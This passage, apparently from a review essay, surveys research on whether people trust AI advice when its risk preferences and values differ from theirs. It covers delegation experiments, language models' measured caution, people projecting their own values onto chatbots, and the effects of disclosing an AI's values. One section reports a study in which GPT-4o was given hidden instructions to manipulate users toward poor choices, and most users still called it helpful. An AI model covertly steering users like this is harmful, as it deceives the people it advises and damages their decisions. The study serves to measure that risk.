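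What counts as accurate therefore depends partly on preference, which makes it harder to tell whether people reject advice because of mismatched values or doubts about competence. A person who says the human forecaster is better may have no false beliefs about the human or the algorithm. She wants near-perfect answers, while the algorithm's designers wanted a low average error. That is a value mismatch as defined here, but a questionnaire would probably record it as low trust in the algorithm's competence.

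### Machines that copy a person's choices

A project with the economists Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer comes closer to a direct test of risk preference. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarizes the results. Participants chose between lotteries and could delegate their choices to an algorithm. One algorithm maximized expected value, so it was risk-neutral whatever the participant's attitude to risk. The other tried to choose as the participant would, judging by her earlier choices, while avoiding clearly bad options.

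Most people delegated to the first algorithm from the start, and clearly fewer delegated to the second. People mostly kept to their decision in later rounds. A payoff of zero made them more likely to drop the algorithm that imitated them, but not the other one. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main reason for the difference.

Here the researchers varied whether the algorithm's risk preference matched the participant's, and the result contradicts the mismatch explanation. Since most people in Holt and Laury's experiment were risk-averse, many participants probably chose an algorithm that took more risk than they would have. They may have seen their own lottery choices as guesses that a machine could improve on. Expected value is also easy to understand, whereas a promise to work out someone's preferences requires more trust. And an algorithm that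 imitates a person perfectly gives her only what she could have chosen herself.

People are partly right to doubt that a machine can learn their risk preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. One AI agent received each person's choices, and another received the written instructions. On 13 new pairs, the agent given the choices made the same choice as the person 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent given the instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about the person.

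Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, with real money at stake. Leaving out people for whom the agents did equally well, 56% picked the one that matched them better, which was not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most were apparently trying to find the better match, since 82% picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. (Ellis and Huang asked about these expectations afterwards, so some people may have been defending their choice.)

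Because this study measured the mismatch but did not manipulate it, and both agents tried to match the participant, it cannot show how much people value a match compared with, say, a higher average payoff. It does show that people can want a machine that chooses as they would and still fail to recognize one.

The instructions that participants wrote also suggest how people think about risk. Words such as "highest" and "chance" appeared five times as often in participants' instructions as in those an AI wrote from the same choices, while words such as "expected" and "value" appeared seven times as often in the AI's. Participants may have been thinking about how much they could win and how often. But they could also have picked up these ideas from the screen, which showed the chance of winning each lottery's top prize.

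The agents were least able to match people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility. Some of the lotteries tested for this. For example, a person might prefer a sure prize to a gamble but reverse that choice when both chances of winning are reduced in proportion. A participant could show up to four such reversals, and each one lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. These participants may have a consistent attitude to risk that is too complicated to put into words, or their preferences may change from one question to the next, in which case a machine cannot match them.

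### Choosing someone to manage money

In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2024), 589 participants made a series of investment decisions and could pay to hand some of them to one of five people who had done the tasks before. Participants saw whether each person had a low, medium or high tolerance for risk. Depending on their group, they also saw a rating of the quality of that person's decisions, that person's earnings, or both.

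The researchers measured each participant's own risk preference from their choices. This preference did not correlate with the risk tolerance of the person they picked. When participants saw all the information, about 30% of delegated decisions went to the person who had earned the most (£8.50), more than to anyone else. That person had a low quality rating and a high risk tolerance, and the earnings were mostly luck. When the researchers hid the earnings, hardly anyone chose that person.

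About half of the participants paid to delegate even when the only choice was between betting on heads or tails for the same prize. Freer and colleagues conclude that many people delegate to avoid responsibility for a bad result. Someone with that motive has little reason to look for an advisor who shares her risk preference. The advisors were all human, though, and people may care more about risk when a machine is choosing.

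In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020) had 550 members of the Swedish public make 25 investment decisions and then offered to replace these with a money manager's decisions. They randomly assigned each person an investment algorithm, a finance professional whose pay rose with the client's results, or a finance professional on a flat fee. People delegated most often to the algorithm and least often to the professional on a flat fee. According to Freer and colleagues, the rates ranged from 17% to 38%.

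The difference between the two professionals suggests that motives matter, because the researchers varied only their pay. The researchers did not manipulate the professionals' risk preferences. Clients could say how much risk they wanted, but professionals interpreted the risk levels so differently that clients who asked for different levels could end up with similar portfolios. An algorithm can apply one definition of each level to everyone, but the study does not show that people preferred it for that reason. People who trusted the algorithm more were more likely to delegate to it, and people who made better decisions on their own were less likely to delegate at all.

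Clients also tended to ask for more risk than they thought they had taken. Holzmeister and colleagues connect this with a theory that compares money managers to doctors and holds that a trusted manager gives anxious clients the confidence to take risks. If that is right, an algorithm that copied a client's past choices would be too cautious for her. Sharing her risk preference could then mean investing as she has done or as she wishes she could, and most studies of matching use only the first meaning.

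Germann and Merkle (2022) also compared delegation to humans and algorithms. According to *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026), the experiment found no strong evidence that investors favour either one. The algorithm inferred the state of the market from the available evidence and maximized expected returns, whatever the client's attitude to risk. A cautious client therefore faced a mismatch, but the researchers did not vary it. We can only infer that the mismatch was not large or obvious enough to turn investors as a group against the algorithm.

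### Trading style and experience

Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, studied whether investors adopt an algorithm that trades as they do. Participants traded three imaginary stocks three times a day for three weeks. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, in an order that varied between participants, and then chose how to trade in the last week.

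The experiment focused on a common bias called the disposition effect, in which investors sell stocks that have gone up and keep those that have gone down. One algorithm did roughly the opposite, buying or selling each stock based on an estimate of how likely it was to rise next. A second algorithm only stopped the participant from trading, which is less profitable but conflicts less with a biased trader's instincts. Gaudeul and Giannetti expected a trade-off, because the investors who most needed the more profitable algorithm would also disagree with it most.

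Most participants chose to trade alone in the last week, although they had traded better with an algorithm. Their own trading style did not consistently predict whether they adopted one. Their choice depended most on how much money they had made alone compared with what they had made with the algorithm. Participants also preferred the active algorithm to the one that blocked trades, and preferred to be able to override it.

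Trading style did matter among people who had traded alone most recently. Those who showed less of the disposition effect were more likely to adopt an algorithm, as the mismatch explanation would predict for the active algorithm. But this effect was small compared with that of recent success. The researchers accounted for investors' risk aversion, but neither algorithm adjusted to it, so the study tests similarity in trading habits more than in attitudes to risk.

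Recent success was a poor guide to the algorithm's quality. Even the better algorithm's decisions were correct only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing. Over 30 independent decisions, an advisor with that record has about a 23% chance of being wrong more often than right. Investors who judge such an advisor by a single week will often reject it because of bad luck.

### Advice tuned to the investor

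Lambrecht and colleagues invited 1,000 people in the UK to a first session, which measured their attitudes to risk and described a ten-week investment study. One group learned that an algorithm would give them advice tailored to their answers. A second learned that the algorithm would invest for them on the same basis unless they overruled it. A control group heard nothing about an algorithm.

Almost 80% of each group joined the longer study, so promising people matched advice attracted no more of them than asking them to invest alone. So many people wanted to take part anyway that the offer of advice may not have been able to raise the number much.

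Differences appeared later. By the final week, about 38% of the control group had moved all their money into a safe, cash-like asset, compared with about 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those whose algorithm invested by default. Taking investors' own attitudes to risk into account, the researchers estimated that the default group's gain over the control group was equivalent to almost £7.50 in guaranteed money, on a starting sum of £50.

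These results show that people can benefit from an algorithm tuned to their risk preference, and that many will leave its decisions in place. They don't show that the tuning made people more willing to use it, because every algorithm was tuned to its user. Testing that would require a comparison group whose advice matched someone else's risk preference. The estimated gain also depends on whether the first session measured people's risk preferences correctly. If it made someone look more cautious than she is, the calculation would treat overly cautious advice as ideal for her.

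Commercial tools may not offer this kind of match. Lambrecht and colleagues cite Scherer and Lehner's (2021) study of one automated advisor that based its recommendations mainly on the customer's goals and how long she planned to invest.

### Advice on riskier investments

If people suspect that machines are reckless, they should resist a machine's advice most when the investment is risky. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found something like this at a large German savings bank, in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. The bank invited customers to invest in personal loans. Customers first made their own decisions and judged how risky each loan was. They could then change their decisions after receiving advice, either from an AI or from a banker who had seen the AI's advice and had the final say over what to recommend.

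Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, and the difference was larger for riskier loans. A third group received the banker's version without learning that AI was involved. They followed it about as closely as customers who knew about both, so a banker working with AI did not seem to impress people more than a banker alone.

A mismatch in risk preference could explain this pattern if customers believed a banker would be more careful with their money than an AI. But the researchers varied who produced the advice, not how much risk the advisor was willing to take, so the mismatch is only an inference. Yang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that human involvement is emotionally reassuring, especially when people feel uncertain. A further online experiment supported this explanation and found no sign that people thought the banker improved the advice.

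Bankers also changed the kind of advice customers received, although its average quality stayed about the same. If they made it more cautious on risky loans, some customers may have followed it because they agreed with it. Reassurance and perceived mismatch are hard to separate, since a customer may feel safer with a banker because she thinks a banker would worry about losing her money.

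## What values do AI advisors have, and what values do people think they have?

The German bank's customers may have preferred a banker's advice on risky loans because they expected a banker to be more careful than an AI. That expectation could be wrong, since recent language models seem slightly more cautious than people on the tests economists use to measure attitudes to risk. In another experiment, people predicted an AI's choices, and their predictions were closer to what people choose than to what the AI chose.

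### How much risk language models take

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 language models with five tasks, repeating each task 100 times per model. The models described their own attitude to risk and rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. They also bet part of a $10 stake on a gamble, and divided money between a stock market fund and government bonds. In the remaining task they chose one of six options, each of which pays the lower amount half the time and the higher amount the other half:

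| Option | Lower payoff | Higher payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| B | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| D | 16 | 52 | 34 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 36 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 36 |

An advisor that compares only averages would choose E or F. People with the risk aversion that Holt and Laury found typical, 0.3 to 0.5, should choose E. Someone who chooses B has a risk aversion of about 1.2 to 3.5, and accepts an average of 30 instead of 36 to guarantee herself at least 24.

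The models varied widely in their willingness to take risks. Their average self-ratings ranged from 0 to 8.1, and in the betting task some staked everything while others staked nothing. Many tended to be cautious, and some called themselves risk-averse in more than 70% of their answers. Even models from the same family could differ sharply.

These differences were fairly stable. When Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by 100, the models' original ranking explained 95% of the variation in their new ranking in the task with the fund and the bonds, and about half in the betting task and the choice among six options.

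The betting task is the hardest to interpret. It offered a 33% chance to win two and a half times the amount bet and a 67% chance to lose that amount. If the winnings come on top of the stake, the bet gains 15.5% on average. If they include the stake, it loses 17.5%, and even a risk-neutral model should bet nothing. A refusal to bet may therefore reflect how a model read the question.

Many of these 50 models are now old. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compares 29 models with 547 people on four measures of risk preference. The models were slightly more risk-averse than the people and less varied, and models from the same provider tended to score alike.

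Because the models' risk preferences vary so little, people who want unusually high or low risk may struggle to find a model that shares their preference, even if they consult several.

The mismatch explanation usually assumes that a machine accepts risks its user would refuse. Language models may more often be more cautious than their users, so the users with most reason to object would be those who want to take more risk than the AI recommends. Many older algorithms do fit the assumption. Those that maximize average payoffs, as in several of the delegation experiments, by design accept more risk than most people would.

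### How safety training affects caution

Some of the models' caution may come from alignment, which is what Ouyang and colleagues call training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The models that ranked higher on a safety leaderboard also tended to be more cautious, but the link was weak and accounted for only about 9% of the variation.

To find out whether this training causes caution, the researchers gave it to five models. They used 178 examples, each of which pairs a good answer to a user with a bad one. The model that changed most was Mistral-7B, a small open model that had received little such training before:

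| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of its own willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet from a stake of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Bet from a stake of $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Choice among six options (A = 1, F = 6) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in the stock market fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Training moved the model's choice among six options from about D to about B. A client with typical risk aversion would have found the model a little too cautious before the training and much too cautious afterwards.

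Training on only the examples about helpfulness, or only those about honesty, also made the model more cautious, even though neither set contained the word "risk". Some of the examples about harmlessness did contain it, so the model might have learned from them to treat risk as bad, but that would not explain the effect of the other two sets.

Before training, Mistral bet $8.16 when told to love risk and $1.78 when told to avoid it. After full training, it bet nothing in either case. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a lasting aversion to risk, but a model that does the same thing whatever its instructions may have lost some of its ability to follow them. Its score on a test of recognizing sentiment also fell from 70% to 17%. A version trained only on harmlessness could still follow the instruction to love risk, and bet $9.00.

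Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduces the appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. This estimate depends heavily on Mistral, which had one of the largest changes in both measures. Before the extra training, GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model from 2024, already gave more than 90% of the preferred answers on each of the three principles, and the training hardly affected its attitude to risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of initial safety training than about the effect of adding more to a commercial model.

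The training also changed Mistral's forecasts. The researchers had it read transcripts of calls in which executives of large US companies discussed their results with investors, and predict whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending. They scored the predictions from −1 for a substantial cut to 1 for a substantial increase. The average score fell from 0.124 before training to 0.001 after training on all three principles. Training on a single principle made the predictions more closely related to companies' later spending, but after training on all three, the predictions had no significant relationship to that spending.

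Ouyang and colleagues describe the fully trained model's forecasts as too conservative. The researchers gave a score of 0 both to "no change" and to answers that the text contained no relevant information, so an average near zero does not necessarily indicate pessimism. The model may have become less likely to give a definite forecast.

Some users ask an AI for a forecast so that they can apply their own attitude to risk. If training changes the AI's forecasts along with its risk preference, these users can't fully avoid the AI's values by ignoring its recommendations.

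### Whether a model has a single risk preference

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) give reasons to doubt our assumption so far that each model has an attitude to risk that researchers can measure. They gave six small open models a 13-question survey that financial planners use to assess clients. All six had an average tolerance for risk when the instructions were neutral. Instructions that encouraged boldness raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 22.7 to 44.6, which counts as high, and instructions that encouraged caution lowered it to 15.9, which counts as low. Two people who use the same model could therefore get quite different advice if they describe what they want in different tones.

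Models with similar survey scores also differed in how they chose between lotteries. Wang and colleagues looked for the utility function that best predicted each model's choices. For one version of Llama, a model from Meta, the best function predicted 94% of new choices. For a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, it predicted only 60%, compared with about 50% for random guessing between two options. An advisor like this may have no consistent risk preference for a user to share or reject.

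The researchers then tried to give the models particular risk preferences. Showing a model up to 40 examples of the choices they wanted did not help. Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, worked much better. With the more effective of two methods, the models made the intended choice in 85% to 98% of new cases.

But this training used lotteries for money, and it changed the models' attitudes to financial risk more than their attitudes to health, ethical or social risks. A model that matches a client's attitude to investment risk could still recommend more or less risk than she wants when she is deciding about surgery.

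*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can judge how much risk suits different kinds of people. Two small open models received descriptions of 400 imaginary people, classified each person's attitude to risk, and then chose between stocks and bonds for them. A harder test used prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities.

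The models made reasonable decisions in the simpler tasks but did worse in the complex ones. Fine-tuning improved how they handled losses. Another language model invented the 400 people, though, so the study can show whether a model's choices fit common expectations about, say, a young man or a retired woman, but not whether it would choose well for a real client.

### What people expect an AI to choose

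A person who rejects an AI's advice because of a value mismatch must believe the mismatch exists. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) measured such beliefs by asking 300 Americans to make nine economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose in the same situations.

Participants earned tokens for their choices, with 1,000 tokens worth $1. Before making their predictions, they saw the chatbot's instructions, which were to decide on behalf of a busy user. They earned 100 tokens for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average answer. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

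| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction of the AI's choice | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days worth choosing over 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
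| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measure this by comparing two distances:

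accuracy = distance from people's choice / (distance from people's choice + distance from the AI's choice)

Both distances are measured from the average prediction. A score of 0 means people expected the AI to choose as people do, and a score of 1 means they predicted its choice perfectly. In the 200-token bet, the prediction was 5 tokens from people's average and 26 from GPT-4o's, for a score of 0.16. The scores for all nine problems were between 0.08 and 0.20. He and colleagues call this error anthropomorphic projection.

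The score for the 100-token bet is misleading because the formula ignores the direction of the error. GPT-4o bet less than people did, but participants expected it to bet more. They scored 0.15, although they would have been more accurate if they had expected GPT-4o to bet the same amount as people.

Participants therefore expected the AI to take slightly more risk than people in both betting problems. In a later experiment, a new group of 300 people predicted what other people would bet, and their predictions showed no such consistent tendency. This is slight evidence that people think of AI as a little reckless, but the differences were only about 5 tokens.

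GPT-4o bet less than people in the first problem and more in the second. It bet 12% of its tokens in the first, where the bet gains 5% on average, and 62% in the second, where the bet gains 25%. People bet 32% and 46%, so GPT-4o responded more strongly to the difference in the odds. A user who saw its caution in the first problem and expected the same in the second would have been wrong.

He and colleagues found a second error, which they call self-projection. Participants expected the AI to choose as they had. If one person bet 10 tokens more than another in the first problem, she expected the AI to bet about 3.7 tokens more. The figure was 4.4 in the second problem and ranged from 1.5 to 4.9 in the others. Everyone was predicting the same AI's answers, so their own preferences did not affect what it would choose.

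Participants might have remembered their own choices and reused them as predictions. To test this, the researchers asked them to predict how much the AI would give away from 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves. People who had given more in the other gift problems expected the AI to give more in this one. Their earlier gifts explained 10% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained at most 4%. Participants seem to have projected their generosity onto the AI rather than repeated a number they remembered.

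The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of AI made better predictions or projected less. The later experiment showed that people also projected their preferences onto other people, about as much as they did onto AI. But their average predictions about other people were much more accurate, because the people they were predicting had similar preferences to their own on average.

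Projecting one's own values onto an AI can be sensible. Someone who knows little about an AI might reason that it learned from people, so her own preferences, which she knows well, are some guide to its preferences. This guess becomes harmful if she is overconfident in it and lets the AI make decisions for her.

The experiment's results may not hold for today's advisors. GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and newer models may choose differently. The bets were also worth only 10 or 20 cents. He and colleagues expect self-projection to last longer than the other error, because it occurs whenever people with different preferences predict the same AI's answers, no matter how closely that AI matches the average person.

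### How projection can lead to bad delegation

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how much harm these errors might do. A person has to choose an amount, such as how much to give to a charity she knows little about. Her loss is the square of the distance between the amount chosen and the amount that would suit her best. She can choose without investigating, put time and effort into learning the details first, or let an AI choose, which takes her no time or effort. The AI has the details but chooses the amount that would suit the average person.

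Suppose that her ideal amount is always 2 units away from the average person's. If she delegates, she loses 4. But if she has a self-projection of 0.5, she expects the AI to share half of her difference from the average:

actual loss = 2² = 4

loss she expects = ((1 − 0.5) × 2)² = 1

If choosing without investigating costs her 2.25 on average, she should never delegate. But she will delegate whenever investigating would cost her more than 1, because delegating then seems to cost the least of the three options.

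A person with more unusual preferences can end up better off than the first person, even though the AI suits her less well. If her ideal amount were 3.2 units from the average, she would expect to lose 1.6², or 2.56, by delegating, so she would keep the decision and lose no more than 2.25.

The other error can leave users worse off when the AI improves. Suppose that everyone wants the same thing and an AI misses it by 3.2 units, but people expect it to miss by only 1.6. They expect to lose 1.6², or 2.56, by delegating, so they keep the decision. A better AI then misses by 2.8 units. People now expect to lose only 1.96 by delegating, and those who would lose more than that by investigating start to delegate. They actually lose 2.8², or 7.84.

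The errors in the experiment were large enough to matter in this model. With an accuracy score of 0.15, people would expect only about 2% of the loss caused by the AI's differences from the average person. They would expect about 31% of the loss caused by their own differences if they projected their values onto the AI as much as they did in the 200-token bet.

But nobody in the experiment delegated a decision, and people may refuse to delegate for other reasons, such as wanting to choose for themselves. The popularity of the risk-neutral algorithm in the lottery experiments by Suraci and her colleagues suggests that others may delegate without looking for similarity.

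The model also assumes that people never overestimate how much an AI differs from them. Anyone who did would delegate too little, and people may make this mistake about moral decisions.

### Why people also expect AI to be calculating

In four studies of moral advice by Myers and Everett (2025), people expected AI advisors to be more utilitarian than human ones and trusted utilitarian advisors less. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that people held a similar belief about algorithms in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs Because of Algorithms' Consequentialist Decision Strategies*. People in both sets of studies thought machines' values differed from humans', while participants in the experiment by He and colleagues overestimated the similarity.

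These findings are compatible if people expect AI to differ from humans but underestimate the difference. In the simplest gift problem, people gave 27 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32. It gave 49, so they were right that it would be more generous but expected only about a fifth of the real difference. If participants had only had to say whether the AI would give more than a person, they would have seemed well aware of the mismatch.

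People can believe that AIs are more calculating than humans and still project their own values onto them. Suppose people rate how acceptable it is to sacrifice one person to save several, from 0 to 10, and their average rating is 5. Each person predicts an AI's rating by starting from 6 and adding 0.4 times the difference between their own rating and the average. Someone whose own rating is 3 predicts 5.2, and someone whose rating is 7 predicts 6.8. The average prediction is 6, which is more utilitarian than people's own average, but people who give higher ratings themselves also predict higher ratings for the AI.

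Another possibility is that people think of AI as calculating only in some situations. The gift problems are a good test, because a person who cared only about the total number of tokens would give everything when the gift doubled and nothing when it halved. GPT-4o partly followed this pattern, giving 64 tokens when the gift doubled, 49 when it stayed the same and 39 when it halved. Participants predicted nearly constant gifts of 33, 32 and 30, so they missed this utilitarian tendency.

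Participants also failed to predict GPT-4o's strategic behaviour. In the guessing game, a player who expects an average guess of 50 should guess about 33, and one who expects others to work this out should guess lower still. GPT-4o's average answer was 24, but participants predicted 49. Someone who imagined AI as a cold calculator would have expected a low number.

People may think about a machine's nature mainly when a decision is obviously moral, or when a researcher asks them to compare a machine with a human. The AI's role may also matter. He and colleagues told participants that the chatbot was choosing for a user, so the participants had some reason to expect choices that a typical user would like, whereas a moral advisor gives its own view of what is right. A study could test these explanations by asking the same people to predict an AI's answers to both kinds of problem, with and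 without a comparison to humans.

In the economic choices that He and colleagues studied, people mostly underestimated the mismatch between their own values and the AI's. Perceived mismatch therefore probably does not explain why people discount an AI's advice on such choices.

### Mismatches that people do not notice

People can even fail to notice that an advisor is working against them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make imaginary decisions with help from GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

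Each decision had one good option and three poor ones. The poor products included one that cost more than the user's budget and one whose subscription fees would add up. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the AI for at least ten turns.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the AI. The first tried to help the participant. The second secretly tried to make the participant prefer a particular poor option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics for influencing people. All three had information about the participant's personality.

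In the product decisions, participants switched to a poor option in about 60% of cases when the AI had a hidden aim. For the helpful AI, the preprint gives 28% in one place and 36% in another. Participants switched to the good option in 32% of cases with the helpful AI and in about 5% with the AIs that had a hidden aim. In the emotional decisions, they switched to a poor option in about 42% of cases when the AI had a hidden aim and in 13% when it did not.

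After the experiment, participants rated how helpful the AI had been and described their impressions of it. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, but some people mentioned them anyway:

| | Helpful AI | AI with a hidden aim | AI with a hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found it helpful (products) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found it helpful (emotional problems) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
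| Mentioned possible hidden motives (products) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned possible hidden motives (emotional problems) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The researchers published a later version of the study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), that version reports that a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring the poor option by about five to eight.

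The AI's instructions gave it the most points for the poor option it was promoting and none for the good one, so the value mismatch could hardly have been larger. Most participants still found the AI helpful, and many followed its advice. This is consistent with the mismatch explanation, which predicts that people will resist advice only if they perceive a mismatch. But it also means we cannot conclude that an AI shares people's aims just because they rely on it heavily.

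Some participants may have been more suspicious than the table shows, because they had to raise the subject themselves. People can also find an advisor helpful without trusting its motives, as with a shop assistant who explains the products well but hopes to sell the most expensive one.

It is unclear whether suspicion protected anyone. In the product decisions, about twice as many people mentioned hidden motives when the AI had a list of tactics, but participants switched to a poor option about equally often either way. Suspicious people may have been just as easy to influence, or the tactics may have made some people suspicious but worked better on the rest, so that the effects cancelled out. Each group had about 39 people, too few to tell.

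The setting also made resistance difficult. Participants were imagining someone else's needs, and the researchers had removed brand names from the products, so people could not draw on what they already knew. They also had nothing of their own to lose by choosing badly. They kept the good option in 30% of emotional decisions, where they could rely more on personal experience, compared with 13% of product decisions.

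A mismatch can also arise unintentionally and go unnoticed. Ouyang and colleagues warn that if a company has built its decisions around one model's attitude to risk, an update could change that attitude without the company knowing. A client who assumes that the AI chooses as she would has little reason to check for such a change.

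## Does disclosing or adjusting an AI's values change how people use its advice?

People cannot object to a value mismatch they do not notice. A company could tell users what its AI values, explain why the AI recommends an option, or let users set the AI's preferences. Researchers have tested versions of all three but have mostly measured how much people relied on the AI, which does not show whether they used its advice better.

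### Relying less and relying selectively

Suppose an AI makes 100 investment suggestions to a saver. Sixty suit her, and 40 carry more risk than she would accept if she thought about it. At first she accepts 80% of both kinds. Then she learns that the AI is bolder than she is, and accepts only 60 suggestions in total. She could get there in two ways:

| | Suitable suggestions accepted | Unsuitable suggestions accepted | Total |
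|---|---|---|---|
| Before she learns about the AI's values | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Afterwards, if she becomes warier of everything | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Afterwards, if she becomes selective | 46 | 14 | 60 |

If each suitable suggestion she accepts is worth $10 to her and each unsuitable one costs her $10, she starts with a gain of $160. General wariness reduces that to $120, while selective reliance raises it to $320. General wariness would help her only if the AI's advice did more harm than good overall, for example if each unsuitable suggestion cost her $20.

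Selective reliance means accepting advice that fits one's preferences and rejecting advice that doesn't. To test for it, a researcher has to know what each person wants and compare how often people accept the two kinds of advice.

Research on accuracy suggests that it is hard to get people to rely on an AI only when it is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with an AI's help. The researchers tried showing a permanent warning about relying on the AI, highlighting the words the AI was unsure about, and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions of the task. But the measures generally didn't improve people's ability to tell when to rely on the AI, and some participants became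 more confident after relying on it badly. These tasks had right answers, so mistakes could be identified in a way that isn't possible when someone accepts advice that conflicts with her values.

### Disclosing an AI's values

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure with 149 people, 73 from India and 76 from the US. Each participant wrote two short texts on topics such as a favourite food or asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing a key.

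To describe the AI's values, the researchers put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to GPT-4o at least ten times each. They showed the answers as bar charts. One chart, for example, showed how important family, work, politics and religion were to the AI. The four groups differed in what they saw and in when they answered the same 15 questions themselves:

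| Group | Before writing | After writing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Answered the questions | |
| AI's values only | Saw the AI's answers | Answered the questions |
| Own values first | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers | |
| Comparison | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers beside their own | |

Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI. Reliance was on average 20% lower in the three groups that saw the AI's values than in the baseline group. Only the group that saw the AI's values without first answering the questions differed significantly from the baseline. Its share was 24%, compared with 36% in the baseline group, a drop of about a third.

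Unlike the baseline group, however, these people saw the AI's values and did not first answer 15 questions about their own. The fairer comparison is between the baseline group and the people who answered the questions and then saw the AI's values, whose fall in reliance was not significant. The analysis also treated each participant's two texts as independent. If each person relied on the AI about equally in both, even the larger drop would not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

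Showing people their own values beside the AI's did not reduce reliance any further. This is some evidence against the idea that people rely less on an AI because its values differ from theirs, since the comparison made every difference visible. Gao and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person and therefore more trustworthy, or that the charts oversimplified what people value, so participants ignored them.

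Another result fits the mismatch explanation better. Among people who saw the AI's values, those whose own answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less, and differences in social values mattered most. They may have responded to the mismatch, or they may have used the suggestions less anyway. If people whose values differed more from the AI's also relied on it less in the baseline group, which wasn't told its values, disclosure would not explain the link. The researchers had the data to check this, but examined the link only in the groups that saw the AI's values. Their analysis also left out participants' country, although the AI contributed 44% of the text for Indian participants and only 18% for Americans.

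The experiment could not test selective reliance, because most suggestions were neutral towards the values in the charts. A phrase about a holiday meal, for example, seldom reflects a view on religion or politics. People who used fewer suggestions were therefore mostly not rejecting advice that clashed with their values. Disclosure may have reminded them generally that the AI had a point of view and that they should supply their own.

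A general reminder can still be useful for this kind of writing. About 60% of the texts by people who saw only the AI's values contained personal details, such as a family recipe, compared with 39% in the baseline group. An investor who ignores a suitable recommendation may lose much more than a writer, who loses little by ignoring a bland but harmless suggestion.

Testing selective reliance would require suggestions that clearly express particular values. Before their experiment with three AI advisors, Park and colleagues asked 42 people to read the advisors' replies without knowing what each was meant to express, and kept only material in which these readers identified the intended recommendation and value at least 85% of the time. An experimenter could use suggestions like these to test whether disclosing an AI's values leads people to reject the suggestions that conflict with their own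 values and accept the rest.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Research on human advisors shows that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave clients worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisors who gained if their clients made a mistake. Clients generally discounted the advice too little, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also make advisors exaggerate more, partly because they expected clients to discount their advice and partly because they felt entitled to exaggerate once clients had been warned.

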